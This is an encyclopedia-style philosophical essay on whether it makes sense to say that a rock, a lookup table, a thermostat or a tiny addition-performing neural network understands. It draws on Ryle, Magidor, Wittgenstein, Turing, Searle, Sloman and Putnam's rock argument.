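# Whether it makes sense to ask if a rock, a lookup table or a small neural network understands

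## The question and the things it is asked about

Machine understanding is a topic in philosophy, psychology and computer science. It concerns whether an artificial system can understand something, such as a language or a branch of arithmetic, and what would have to be true of the system for it to do so. Much of the current argument is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but the same question comes up for far smaller systems. One example is a neural network that has a few dozen adjustable numbers and adds ten-digit numbers without error. People sometimes dismiss the question of whether it understands addition by saying that one might as well ask whether a rock does.

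This reply could mean that the answer is no, as plainly for the network as for the rock. It could also mean that the question makes no sense in either case, or that it has an answer nobody has any reason to look for. An argument for one of these claims may not support the others. The first two even seem incompatible, since a question presumably has to make sense before its answer can be "no". To separate these claims, it helps to ask one well-formed question about the same few objects each time.

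### Four objects

A rock's inputs are heat, light, pressure and impacts. Inside it, atoms vibrate, the material expands slightly as it warms, and cracks sometimes widen. Its outputs are heat, movement and fragments. Nobody has matched any of these to numbers or words, so a rock gives no answers, right or wrong, until someone decides which of its states to read as answers.

A lookup table is a store of ready-made answers, one for each input. To give the sum of two numbers, the system finds the entry for that pair and returns it, without doing any addition. A table for the sums of single digits has 100 entries and fits on a postcard, but a table for every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 9,999,999,999 needs $10^{20}$ entries.

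A thermostat turns a heater on or off depending on the temperature of the room. In the old mechanical kind, a strip of two metals bends as it warms and straightens as it cools, opening or closing an electrical contact at a set point. A thermostat has a function and can fail at it, as when the strip sticks and the heater stays off in a cold room.

Stratos Idreos, a computer scientist at Harvard, explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that a neural network contains numbers, called weights, which start out random. The network uses the weights to perform mathematical operations on data and produce a result. Training adjusts the weights until the results are mostly right. A network is "small" if it has few enough parts, or a simple enough task, for people to describe most of its workings.

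Real examples exist. The researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a public contest for the smallest transformer (the network design behind language models) that can add two ten-digit numbers. An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 held-out pairs right. The smallest trained network on one version of his list has 62 parameters, meaning adjustable numbers, and the smallest with parameters that a person set by hand has 10. Zarechnev and Claude (2026), in *MicroAdder*, report a trained network with 57, though that figure is their own claim. (Claude is an AI model, which Zarechnev lists as co-author.)

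This network takes in the digits of both numbers, lowest digit first, and outputs the sum one digit at a time. Three parameters represent the ten digits as evenly spaced points along an arc of a circle. An attention step, which combines information from different places in the input, uses position to select the digits needed for the next digit of the sum. Two further units then detect carries. Zarechnev and Claude report that, after about five minutes of training on a single graphics processor, the network made no mistakes on 10,010 test sums.

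### Does S understand T?

*Machine understanding*, a 2026 review article by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, treats understanding as a relation between a system S and a target T, so the question is always "Does S understand T?" On this view, "Does the network understand?" leaves out the target and is incomplete in the same way as "Is Leeds further north?"

S has to come first because the same name can cover several systems. "The network" might mean any of four levels that Chen and colleagues distinguish: a general design such as the transformer (base), one trained copy with its weights fixed (trained), that copy with access to outside resources such as the internet (embedded), or a larger unit that includes the person who gives it instructions (distributed). A claim that holds at one level can fail at another. In the adding contest, a network needs some ordinary program around it to pass digits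 in and out, and a contestant could write that program so that it lines up the digits and tracks the carries. Papailiopoulos's rules exclude such entries on the grounds that the program is solving the problem instead of the network. Anyone who asks whether "it" understands addition also has to decide what "it" includes. The same applies to a lookup table, since a table on paper does nothing until a clerk or a mechanism finds the entries.

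T needs the same care. "Addition" might mean sums of numbers up to ten digits, sums of any whole numbers, or the operation together with its properties, such as the fact that the order of the numbers makes no difference. The tests of the 57-parameter network bear only on the narrowest of these. The choice of T may also change the kind of understanding in question, since understanding a programming language is probably different in kind from understanding a person. For a thermostat, the natural candidate is the temperature of one room rather than thermodynamics. For a rock, it is hard to find any candidate. Falling in accordance with the law of gravity doesn't show that a rock understands the law, since a person who has never heard of it falls in the same way.

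### What the relation could consist in

Once S and T are settled, the remaining problem is what relation must hold between them. Chen and colleagues begin from the commonsense idea that to understand something is to see how it fits together, but note that theories soon diverge. They sort the theories into two core accounts and add two requirements that a theorist may attach to either.

On a *model-based* account, understanding depends on a system's representations, algorithms or other internal properties. For example, a network trained on taxi routes predicted routes well, but the street map implicit in its predictions contained impossible streets. On a model-based account, this counts against the claim that the network understands the city's layout, however good its routes are. One difficulty for the account is that a system might have the right inner structure but fail to use it properly.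 A person's brain might encode Newton's law of gravitation while she keeps misapplying it, and most people would hesitate to say that she understands the law. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) raises a different doubt, about whether an inner model of the world is enough for human-like understanding.

On an *ability-based* account, understanding consists in what the system can do, whatever goes on inside it. The classic example comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. Someone understands "bottle" if she can use the word appropriately in different contexts. The difficulty is that a test covers only some cases, so the tester has to decide how far to extrapolate from the results. For example, the tester might have to decide whether 10,010 correct sums show an ability to add ten-digit numbers or a general ability to add.

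On an ability-based account, a good test score can be part of what understanding *is*, while on a model-based account it can only be evidence about what happens inside the system. So two people may agree on every measurement and still disagree about understanding. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary programs, LOOK-UP, which retrieves the distances that objects fall, and EQUATION, which calculates them.

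The first possible addition is a requirement about *history*, that the system must have acquired its model or ability through the right connection to the target. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex over many conversations. It has never met a second patient, also called Alex, who is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Anyone inclined to say that the therapist understands only the first Alex is relying on history, because its internal state and abilities would be the same whichever Alex it had talked to.

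The hand-coded networks in the adding contest are a less fanciful case. They were never trained on a single sum. A history requirement would not necessarily rule them out, because the people who chose their parameters knew how to add, and Chen and colleagues allow that people can connect a system to the world. A defender of the requirement would have to say which histories count. Chen and colleagues know of nobody who has developed the requirement into a general account of understanding.

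The other added requirement is *experience*. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, she means that her daughter may know the word but hasn't had the experience. On this view, the daughter can't fully understand love without it. The requirement seems more tempting for love or grief than for addition. It is also the hardest to apply to a machine, since researchers have no widely accepted way to measure experience.

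A theorist can combine these options. Chen and colleagues endorse no single account, and offer a procedure that works with any of them:

1. Say which system S is, and at which level.
2. Say what the target T is.
3. Say which notion of understanding is in play, including any requirement about history or experience.
4. Check whether the evidence fits that notion and supports a claim of that breadth. If it doesn't, narrow S or T.
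5. Answer the question.

For the 57-parameter adder, S is the trained network with its parameters fixed, run by a general-purpose program that feeds each output digit back in. T is the sums of whole numbers up to ten digits long. S reportedly added 10,000 random pairs and 10 deliberately awkward ones, all correctly. This evidence fits both T and an ability-based account of understanding that requires only correct sums, so on that account the answer is yes.

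The answer is yes because that account requires so little, and it would also be yes for a complete lookup table. Anyone who finds this absurd doesn't really hold that account, and has to say what else understanding requires. One possible requirement comes from the philosopher James Woodward, who ties understanding to the ability to answer questions about what would happen if things had been different. The adder meets a version of this requirement, since its output changes correctly when a digit in the input changes. But it has no way to take in the question of how the sum would look if people counted in eights. We have to argue about how demanding the standard should be, because testing the adder on more sums won't settle it.

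### Intelligence and consciousness

Understanding is a relation to a particular target, whereas people usually ascribe intelligence to a system across many tasks. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by exchanging text, is a criterion for intelligence. The adder would fail it immediately because it can only produce digits, but this doesn't settle whether it understands addition.

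Many people think consciousness is also a separate matter. In an essay for the collection *The Future of the Brain*, the philosopher Ned Block describes consciousness as what it is like to have an experience. He contrasts it with cognition, which includes thought, reasoning, memory and decision, all of which can occur unconsciously. If understanding is part of cognition in this sense, a system could understand something even if there is nothing it is like to be that system.

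Some philosophers disagree with this. In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, Bourget (2015) considers a person with no colour vision who believes that ripe tomatoes are red. He argues that she has the belief but doesn't grasp the fact, and he thinks conscious experience explains the difference better than the inferences she can draw. McSweeney, in *Why Mary Left Her Room*, agrees that grasping is a matter of experience rather than inference. The disagreement also affects arguments about machines. In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) imagine a chatbot that excels on every possible benchmark, seemingly without any experience. They argue that different schools of AI research would disagree about whether it understands because they define the word differently. Choosing a definition belongs to step three of the five-step procedure, and someone who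 chooses one without saying so will probably talk past everyone else.

### Four verdicts

The procedure allows two verdicts, yes and no, and the remark about the rock suggests two more.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that current neural networks often understand properties of the systems they model. In his account, a network understands such a property when it has an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the system, and supports reliable prediction. He adds that this understanding usually falls short of the scientific ideal.

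John Searle gave the best-known argument for answering no on principle. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he holds that no program is sufficient by itself for thinking, and that a thinking machine would need causal powers equivalent to a brain's. If he is right, nobody needs to inspect the adder's program to know that running it isn't enough. People answer no about a rock for the more modest reason that they find nothing in it that looks like a candidate for understanding.

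"The number two is green" is a category mistake because it applies a predicate to a kind of thing that the predicate does not seem to fit. Someone might hold that "the network understands addition" is also a category mistake, and therefore senseless. Test scores would have no bearing on that claim, because it is about the word "understands" and the kind of thing a network is.

The question may be meaningful but not worth asking. In *The threats to computing science*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called the question whether machines can think "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim". Mind Hacks' *Dijkstra on thinking machines* (2005) reproduces the line. A submarine moves through the water at the same speed whether or not people call it swimming. Dijkstra was talking about thinking, not understanding, but his complaint resembles one reading of the rock remark.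 He was disputing the question's relevance, which doesn't imply that the question is nonsense.

This last verdict can hold even if the question has a true yes-or-no answer that nobody bothers to find. Unlike the other verdicts, it also depends on who is asking and what they would do with the answer.

*A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks* separates the conceptual question of which criteria a being must meet to understand language from the empirical question of whether a given being meets them. For a very small network with 57 parameters, the empirical question is unusually easy to investigate, because a person can print all the parameters on one page and trace what they do. Most of the remaining disagreement will be about the criteria. With a large language model, both questions are open, so it is harder to tell what people are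 disagreeing about.

The sections that follow take the checks in order, starting with whether the question has a sense, an answer and a use.

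## Whether the question has a sense, an answer and a use

People who agree that "the rock understands Chinese" sounds wrong can still disagree about whether it is senseless, false or just useless to say. The same question arises for "the network understands addition", where the answer matters more. Someone who rejects that sentence as nonsense has no reason to look inside the network, but anyone who calls it false should be able to say what the network lacks.

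### Ryle's notion and its rivals

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the term "category mistake". In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he describes a visitor who has seen a university's colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is. The visitor thinks the university is another building, when it is how everything he has seen is organised. Ryle thought philosophers made the same mistake when they treated the mind as an extra thing behind what a person does. He had earlier applied the idea to single sentences. Because "Saturday is in bed" is absurd but "Gilbert Ryle is in bed" is not, he concluded that Saturday and Ryle belong to different categories.

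These may not be the same error. Someone who searched the adder's 57 parameters for its understanding, as if it were an extra item, would be repeating the visitor's mistake. But a person who merely says that the network understands addition isn't looking for an extra item. To show that she is making an error, a critic needs the version about sentences, which *The Riddle of Understanding Nonsense* (Bogucki, 2023) quotes from Ryle. On that version, a sentence with familiar words and regular grammar can still be absurd because one expression is of the wrong type to go with another.

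What exactly is wrong with such a sentence? Ofra Magidor, in *Category Mistakes* (2013), works through the rival answers, and she returns to them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, an article with the same title as her book. Noam Chomsky argued in 1965 that category mistakes are ungrammatical. Most linguists now seem to think that they are grammatical but meaningless. Some philosophers grant them a meaning but no truth value, so that "the rock understands Chinese" would be neither true nor false. Others hold that they are simply false, and sound bad because nobody has a reason to assert anything so obviously false. (One difficulty for this last idea is that "2 + 2 = 5" is just as obviously false and doesn't tempt anyone to call it meaningless.)

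Magidor's own answer relies on presupposition, which is something a sentence takes for granted. "George stopped smoking" presupposes that George used to smoke, and it sounds odd among people who know he never did. Similarly, "is green" presupposes that its subject has a colour, and the number two has none. For the rock, the idea would be that "understands Chinese" presupposes that its subject is the sort of thing that either understands or fails to understand. Philosophers disagree about whether a sentence loses its truth value when its presupposition fails. Magidor (2016), in *Response to Abrusán, Shaw, and Elbourne*, holds that it doesn't, so on her account the sentence about the rock can be both odd and false.

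Saying that the proposition "the rock understands Chinese" is neither true nor false leads to a contradiction if we accept two common principles. Let $p$ be that proposition. The principles are that $p$ is true if and only if $p$, and that $p$ is false if and only if $\neg p$. If $p$ is not true, the first principle gives $\neg p$. If $p$ is not false either, the second gives $\neg\neg p$, which contradicts $\neg p$. The argument is Timothy Williamson's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders can escape it by giving up the principles, as some philosophers already do because of sentences such as "this sentence is false". Giving them up just to avoid assigning a truth value to a claim about a rock seems excessive.

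### Three sentences about rocks

If "the rock understands Chinese" is meaningless, it is hard to explain how any longer sentence that contains it, or something like it, could be meaningful. Three such sentences give reason to doubt that it is meaningless.

If a sentence is meaningless, its negation should be too. This holds for clear category mistakes, since "the number two isn't green" sounds just as bad as "the number two is green". But "the rock understands nothing" sounds true, if a little pompous. Someone who thinks it is meaningless to say that a rock understands can reply that the speaker may only be objecting to the use of "understands" about rocks. Similarly, someone who says "Jill is not happy, she is elated" is objecting to the word "happy", not denying that Jill is happy in the ordinary sense. This reply is less convincing when the sentence serves as a reason, as in "it understands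 nothing, so stop explaining", because the speaker then seems to be drawing a conclusion from a fact about the rock.

"The rock understands nothing" is also a problem for the presuppositional account. Presuppositions survive negation, which is why "the king of France isn't bald" still suggests that France has a king. So "the rock understands nothing" should sound about as bad as the sentence about the number two, but it doesn't. Magidor's partial explanation is that listeners find some presuppositions easier to grant for the sake of conversation than others. She observes that saying a rock is thinking about the theory of relativity doesn't sound as bad as saying a number is. A simpler explanation is that the claim that a rock understands is mostly just false, and not much of a category mistake.

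The sentence "She believes the rock understands" can be true, since some people sincerely believe that stones have minds or spirits. But if a sentence gets its meaning from the meanings of its parts, and "the rock understands" has no meaning, it is hard to see how the whole sentence could have one. One reply is that nobody competent with the words could really hold such a belief. Magidor finds this thought in the linguist Nicholas Asher, who doubts that a competent speaker can even entertain a category mistake. The reply may be right about the belief that numbers are green, but it looks plainly wrong about what people believe of stones.

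Another reply treats the report as being about words, so that it means she is disposed to accept the sentence "the rock understands". Manish Oza wants to keep nonsense as a term of criticism, but in *Nonsense* he argues that this reply can't be a complete account. He compares "It is nonsense to say that a picture is a fact" with the same sentence with its last part in German. An English speaker who knows no German learns less from the second version, though both tell her that some string of words expresses no thought. So the clause must do more than quote those words.

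People can reason with the sentence "If rocks understood, we would ask them." Someone might take the fact that we don't ask rocks anything as a sign that they don't understand. But a meaningless sentence is usually assumed to imply nothing and follow from nothing. Oza explains reasoning with nonsense as a kind of pretence. A person under the illusion that some nonsense makes sense has entered a pretence that it is meaningful, and she draws her inferences within that pretence. Bogucki also defends a pretence theory, though he thinks Oza's version has shortcomings, and applies his own to fairy tales in which a pot drinks coffee. Oza doesn't say which sentences are nonsense, but anyone who thinks the sentence about rocks is nonsense can use his explanation.

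This is a decent reply, and it probably keeps the three sentences from refuting the meaninglessness view outright. But someone who believes that stones talk isn't obviously pretending. And even when people are pretending, if we can fill in the story (the rocks would answer, they would answer differently if we asked in a language they didn't know, and so on), we seem to know what would make the sentence true. The more of the story we can fill in, the odder it is to insist that the sentence had no meaning.

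A different argument seems stronger for this topic. "Whatever is in that room understands Chinese" is plainly meaningful when a woman from Beijing is in the room. A sentence's meaning doesn't change with the occasion, so this one means the same when the room contains a rock or a computer and the speaker doesn't know it. Magidor makes the same point about numbers with "the thing I am thinking about is green." Someone who calls the question meaningless could fall back on the claim that the sentence is meaningful but expresses no content on that occasion. That is a weaker claim, and we would have to find out what is in the room before deciding whether it holds.

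Some philosophers still defend the standard view that category mistakes are nonsense. Bogucki lists Peter Hacker and Hans-Johann Glock among its recent defenders, and Glock's *Nonsense Made Intelligible* (2015) discusses the contrast between nonsense and falsehood at length. Even if they are right that talk of green numbers is nonsense, they would need a further argument that saying a network "understands" is a category mistake. It isn't enough that the sentence sounds wrong. Magidor points out that "space-time is curved" would probably have been a standard example of a category mistake before the theory of relativity, though it was true all along.

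### What resembles a living human being

Such an argument might come from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on stones and machines. In section 281 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he holds that we can say something has sensations, sees or is blind, is conscious or unconscious, only if it is a living human being or behaves like one. On this view, we can't call a stone blind any more than we can say it sees. An imagined objector replies that in a fairy tale even a pot can see and hear. Wittgenstein agrees, but points out that the pot can also talk, as a human being does.

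In section 284 of the Philosophical Investigations, Wittgenstein asks the reader to look at a stone and imagine it having sensations. He wonders how anyone could even get the idea of ascribing a sensation to a thing, and says one might as well ascribe it to a number. With a wriggling fly the difficulty disappears, and it seems possible to ascribe pain. In sections 359 and 360 he asks whether a machine could think or be in pain, and replies by asking whether the human body is such a machine, since it surely comes as close as anything could. When an objector insists that a machine can't think, Wittgenstein says that this isn't an empirical statement. We say only of a human being, and of what is like one, that it thinks, although we also say it of dolls and perhaps of spirits.

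These remarks don't rule machines out, though people sometimes cite them as if they did. They imply that experiments can't settle whether machines think, but they make the question depend on a comparison with human beings, whom a machine can resemble more or less closely. They also count against treating the network like the rock, because they exclude the stone on the ground that nothing in its behaviour gives us a basis for applying our words to it. Wittgenstein mainly discusses sensation in 281 and 284 and thinking in 359 and 360, so applying the remarks to understanding requires a further step. He takes that step elsewhere in the book, where he connects understanding with being able to do something.

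*A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks* develops this into two requirements for understanding a language. First, the system must do about as well as people at tasks whose success we can only describe in terms of language, such as translating a text correctly. An ape that presses a button marked "banana" doesn't meet this requirement, since success for the ape is getting a banana. Second, the system must be flexible enough to handle texts it hasn't met and, after some further training, new kinds of task. A system that turns Chinese into perfect English but can never learn to answer a simple question about a Chinese text has presumably memorised a great deal or found some shortcuts. The idea of flexibility comes from an account of intelligence by Glock, who also defends the view that category mistakes are nonsense.

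The paper dates its model results to December 2022 and concludes that the systems of the time were close to understanding language but not there yet. One reason was that BERT, an early language model from Google, completed "a robin is a ..." and "a robin is not a ..." with almost the same words. That evidence is now old, and the paper expected later models to overcome such errors. The form of the argument still applies. It sets out what would count as understanding, checks the systems against that, and answers no for a reason that a better system could remove. If the question were nonsense, no improvement in the systems could change the verdict. The paper also concedes that most Wittgenstein scholars may disagree, because they tie understanding to a kind of normativity that, for practical purposes, only humans have.

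### Turing's substitute and Dijkstra's submarine

Alan Turing opens *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" and almost immediately replaces it with a closely related question in less ambiguous words. He reasons that if the answer depended on how people normally use "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which he considers absurd. Later in the paper he calls the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

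Turing's substitute question starts from a party game. A man and a woman, out of sight, exchange typed messages with an interrogator who has to work out which is which, and the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asks whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He guessed that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

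"Too meaningless" is a strange phrase if meaninglessness is all or nothing, as it was for Ryle, but Turing seems to mean that the question is too vague to work on. In the same paper he predicts that by the end of the century educated people will speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, which suggests he didn't expect the words to stay senseless. He also considers the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He finds this objection strong, but replies that it needn't trouble anyone if a machine does play the game well. So he meant success in the game to be informative, but failure, including the adder's, doesn't settle whether a machine thinks.

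Dijkstra's comparison with swimming submarines offers no substitute question. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but hesitate to say that submarines swim, and nobody learns anything about wings or hulls from that difference in usage. If "understands" works like "swims", someone who knows everything about what the network does has nothing left to find out and only has to choose a word.

Dijkstra's submarine comparison works because everybody already knows how a submarine moves. It works less well for two sealed boxes that give correct sums, one containing a lookup table and the other the small adder. Someone who asks whether a box "really understands addition or has just got the answers stored" may be using "understands" loosely, but she is asking about a real difference, and she doesn't yet know which box she has. Once she opens the boxes and traces every part, Dijkstra's complaint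 becomes much more persuasive. It therefore probably fits the 57-parameter adder better than it fits a large language model, whose workings people know far less well.

### Clear cases or a list of features

John Searle thinks the question has an answer for simple machines. In *Minds, brains, and programs* he writes that he understands stories in English, less well in French, even less well in German, and not at all in Chinese. He says his car and his adding machine understand nothing, because "they are not in that line of business". He concedes that there are degrees and kinds of understanding, and that in some cases it may be a matter for decision whether somebody understands something. But he says his argument only needs some cases where "understand" clearly applies and some where it clearly doesn't.

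"Not in that line of business" sounds almost like Ryle talking about categories, but Searle states his view with a negative sentence, "understands nothing", and treats it as true. When people say that a door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell, Searle calls this metaphor, and thinks we talk this way because our tools are extensions of our own purposes. Calling such sentences metaphors fits badly with the idea that they are literally meaningless. On one leading account of metaphor, which goes back to Paul Grice, a listener notices that the literal claim is absurdly false or irrelevant and looks for something else the speaker might mean. She can do that only if the sentence makes a literal claim.

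Searle's clear cases show that vagueness is no excuse for giving up on the question. We can call one man bald even if another is hard to classify. But the examples don't show where the clear cases end. A 1980 adding machine and the 57-parameter adder do much the same job, but the adder learned to do it from examples, and someone could think that this matters. To show that the adder doesn't understand, Searle would need his general argument against programs, the Chinese room, because the comparison with an adding machine isn't enough.

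In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, a 1985 paper for the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI, Aaron Sloman thinks the ordinary word "understanding" stands for a cluster of capabilities, and that different people, animals and machines have different parts of it. He thinks that asking which capabilities are necessary for *real* understanding credits the word with "spurious precision". He refuses to answer yes or no, and proposes instead to list the capabilities and see which of them a given system has.

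His list concerns a system that uses symbols to refer to things in some world, which can include the system's own memory. In the simplest case, a symbol refers to an object for the system if the symbol makes the system's activities involve that object, and it denotes an action if it makes the system perform the action. Symbols refer to numbers if the system handles them in the ways characteristic of counting and adding. From there the list becomes more demanding:

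- the meaning of a complex symbol depends on its parts and how they are put together
- the system can examine and alter its own symbols
- it can tell true formulas from false ones and correct stored errors
- it can draw inferences and extend its language
- it can use symbols to set goals and make plans

Ordinary computers in 1985 had several of these features even without an AI program. Sloman concluded that these computers attach meanings "of a primitive sort" to symbols, regardless of how people interpret the symbols.

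The entry on truth shows how much a single feature can involve. A computer may use 1 for true and 0 for false, but if someone swapped the two labels and also swapped "and" with "or", the formal operations would come out the same, so those operations alone don't make 1 mean *true*. Sloman suggests that a difference appears when the system can check its stored statements, because true ones tend to survive checking. He also suggests that a deeper difference appears when the system has desires, because true beliefs generally help it satisfy them. He regards desires as a large part of human understanding, because what people understand matters to them. He thinks a machine without desires could be a perfect slave, but that nobody should put it in charge of a company or of children.

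Sloman's refusal to say yes or no is slightly uneven, since his paper opens by stating that filing cabinets, copiers and card-sorters understand nothing, which is an answer. He can consistently say this, because a system with none of the features doesn't understand under any way of drawing the line. But his disagreement with Searle is therefore smaller than it looks at the bottom of the scale and larger in the middle, where Searle would put an ordinary computer alongside the car and Sloman would not. Listing features also doesn't settle which ones belong on the list, and someone who thinks understanding requires experience will find it incomplete however long it gets. Sloman answers that whether a machine really has *this* experience is ultimately an ethical question, which requires a practical decision about how to treat such machines.

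### The four objects, and the jump from pointless to meaningless

Several of these views treat the rock, the lookup table, the thermostat and the small network alike. If "understands" applies only to living things, then saying that any of the four understands is meaningless, neither true nor false, or trivially false, depending on which account of category mistakes is right. Searle would say that none of them understands, and would take "the thermostat understands that the room is cold" as metaphor. All four would immediately lose Turing's imitation game. For Dijkstra, whether to say that each one understands would be a choice of words. The remaining views distinguish between the objects, at least slightly.

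| View | Rock (Chinese) | Lookup table (addition) | Thermostat (room temperature) | Small network (addition) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magidor | Odd, and false | True or false, however odd | True or false, however odd | Could be true even if it sounds odd |
| Wittgenstein | Behaviour gives the word no grip | Gives sums as a person would | Reacts to cold, and does little else | Gives sums as a person would |
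| *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception* | Performs no task | Has the answers by heart | Success is a warm room, as with the ape's banana | Handles new sums but no new tasks |
| Sloman | No features | Symbols go in and out, but it adds nothing | One state makes it act | Adds with composite symbols, but has no goals and checks nothing |

Some of these entries stretch the views. *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception*, for example, is about language, and addition is at best a very small language. But the entries still show what is wrong with dismissing the network by comparing it to the rock. The comparison adds nothing on views that treat all four objects alike, because those views already settle the question for the network, and it is wrong on views that separate them, because the network has features the rock lacks.

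Some people accept that the question about the rock has a sense and an answer, but think it pointless. They may well be right, but it doesn't follow that the question is meaningless, though the two are easy to confuse. It is pointless to ask whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on his head when he crossed the Rubicon, and nobody will ever answer the question. But anyone who knows what hairs and even numbers are understands it, and, leaving aside borderline hairs, it has a yes-or-no answer.

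A pointless question can also become useful. Suppose a bank is about to run its accounts on the 57-parameter adder. The bank could lose money if the adder has not grasped addition and only does well on the sums that somebody happened to test, so it now has a reason to ask whether the adder has grasped addition. The question means the same as it did before the bank took an interest, and that interest could not have given it a sense if it had lacked one.

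Asking a question usually suggests that the answer isn't already obvious to everyone, so it is strange to ask whether a rock understands Chinese. That strangeness makes it easy to conclude, wrongly, that the question has no sense. The philosopher W. V. Quine suspected something like this in 1960, when he described the view that category mistakes are meaningless as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences".

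## Whether a rock can be said to compute anything

In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that challenges the seemingly obvious answer that a rock understands nothing. He claimed to prove that every ordinary physical object carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. Many people in AI and cognitive science think that anything that carries out the right computation has a mind, whatever it is made of. If both claims are right, a rock has a mind, and it understands anything that can be understood just by carrying out a computation of that kind.

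Putnam took his result as a reason to give up the idea that minds are computations, not as evidence that rocks have minds. The proof also matters to people who never held that idea. If the proof works, whatever we mean by saying that a network carries out addition is equally true of a rock. Philosophers call the relation between an abstract computation and a physical system that carries it out *implementation*, and most replies to Putnam are proposals about what it requires.

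### Automata and mappings

Putnam's theorem is about finite-state automata. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for passing from one to the next. Mark Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, borrows an example from Turing's 1950 paper. A wheel clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless someone applies a brake, and a lamp is on in one of the three positions. The automaton for this wheel has three states, and the brake is its input:

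| | q1 | q2 | q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next state, brake off | q2 | q3 | q1 |
| Next state, brake on | q1 | q2 | q3 |
| Lamp | off | off | on |

Without the brake it would be an *inputless* automaton, which can only run through q1, q2 and q3 over and over.

The table doesn't mention wheels, so we need a way to connect it to this particular wheel. A natural suggestion is to match the wheel's positions to the table's states so that the wheel's changes of position follow the table's rules. On what philosophers call the simple mapping account, a system implements an automaton if there is a mapping $f$ from physical states to formal states such that, for every rule $P \to Q$, whenever the system is in a physical state $p$ with $f(p) = P$, it goes into a state $q$ with $f(q) = Q$. *Computation in Context* (2024) notes in the account's favor that it uses only the familiar notion of a structure-preserving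 map and fits a wide range of computational models. But the account doesn't limit which physical states can be mapped to the same formal state, and Putnam's proof depends on this.

### Putnam's proof

The philosopher David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof, which takes up a few pages in an appendix to Putnam's book *Representation and Reality*. It concerns ordinary open systems, meaning objects that outside influences can reach. Putnam assumes that such an object is never in exactly the same total physical state at two different times. His reason is that radiation and gravity from some natural clock always reach it and leave it slightly changed. He also assumes that physical change is continuous, though this matters only for a claim about causes at the end. The construction then goes as follows:

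1. Choose an object and a stretch of time, such as a rock from 12:00 to 12:07.
2. Cut the time into as many intervals as the automaton needs. Here there are seven, each a minute long.
3. Group together all the total states the rock passes through in the first minute and call the group s1. Call the group for the second minute s2, and so on. No total state comes up twice, so the groups don't overlap.
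4. Write down the states the automaton should go through. Putnam's automaton alternates between two states, so it goes through ABABABA.
5. Define the physical state *a* as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and *b* as "s2 or s4 or s6". Map *a* to A and *b* to B.

The rock has now gone through the required sequence. Putnam also argues that being in *a* caused the rock to go into *b*, since a mathematically omniscient being who knew the rock's state and everything acting on its boundary could work out what it would do next. The argument doesn't depend on anything specific to rocks or to alternation, so he concludes that every ordinary open system implements every inputless finite-state automaton.

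Chalmers thinks the proof fails, but not because "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" isn't a real state. He doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support that objection. The flaw he identifies is easier to see in a smaller case.

### Four minutes of a rock

Suppose an automaton alternates A, B, A, B, and a rock passes through four distinct states, s1, s2, s3 and s4, in four minutes. If we define A as "s1 or s3" and B as "s2 or s4", the rock goes through the same sequence as the automaton.

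| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
| Label | A | B | A | B |

The mapping is correct in several respects. At every moment the rock has exactly one label, and the labels come in the right order. The rock was also really in each of the physical states being labelled, whether or not anyone drew up a table.

The labels cover only what happened in those four minutes. The automaton requires s4 to lead to an A, but the rock's next state has no label yet, so we can only wait for it and then call it A. If a cloud had covered the sun after the first minute, the rock would have gone into a state on neither list.

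We also learn very little about the rock from the labels. There are four possible automata with two states and no inputs, because A can lead to either state and so can B. We can label the same four minutes to match a run of each. AAAA works if each state leads to itself, ABBB if both lead to B, and BAAA if both lead to A. The fourth automaton is the one in the table. Since the rock's history would have matched whichever automaton we picked, the match is no evidence that the rock runs any of them.

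Two people could use a working ABAB device to take turns, but with the rock they would have to remember whose turn it was to know what to call its next state. Similarly, to read the sum of 7,215 and 388 off a rock, someone first has to know that the sum is 7,603 and then name a state of the rock after that number. In the University of Pittsburgh's *Does a Rock Perform Every Computation?* (2009), the philosopher John Norton describes having a similar thought during a talk on the subject. He guessed that the map from the rock to the computation would have to be as richly structured as a computer, and that this might separate spurious cases of computation from genuine ones. A forum post, *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, also says that arguments for computation in such objects fail on grounds of computational complexity.

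### Searle's wall

John Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, says that "the wall behind my back is right now implementing the Wordstar program". He says it implements Wordstar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same form as the program. He adds that a big enough wall implements every program, including any that the brain implements. He doesn't give a construction like Putnam's, but the definition of computation he is attacking requires only a matching pattern.

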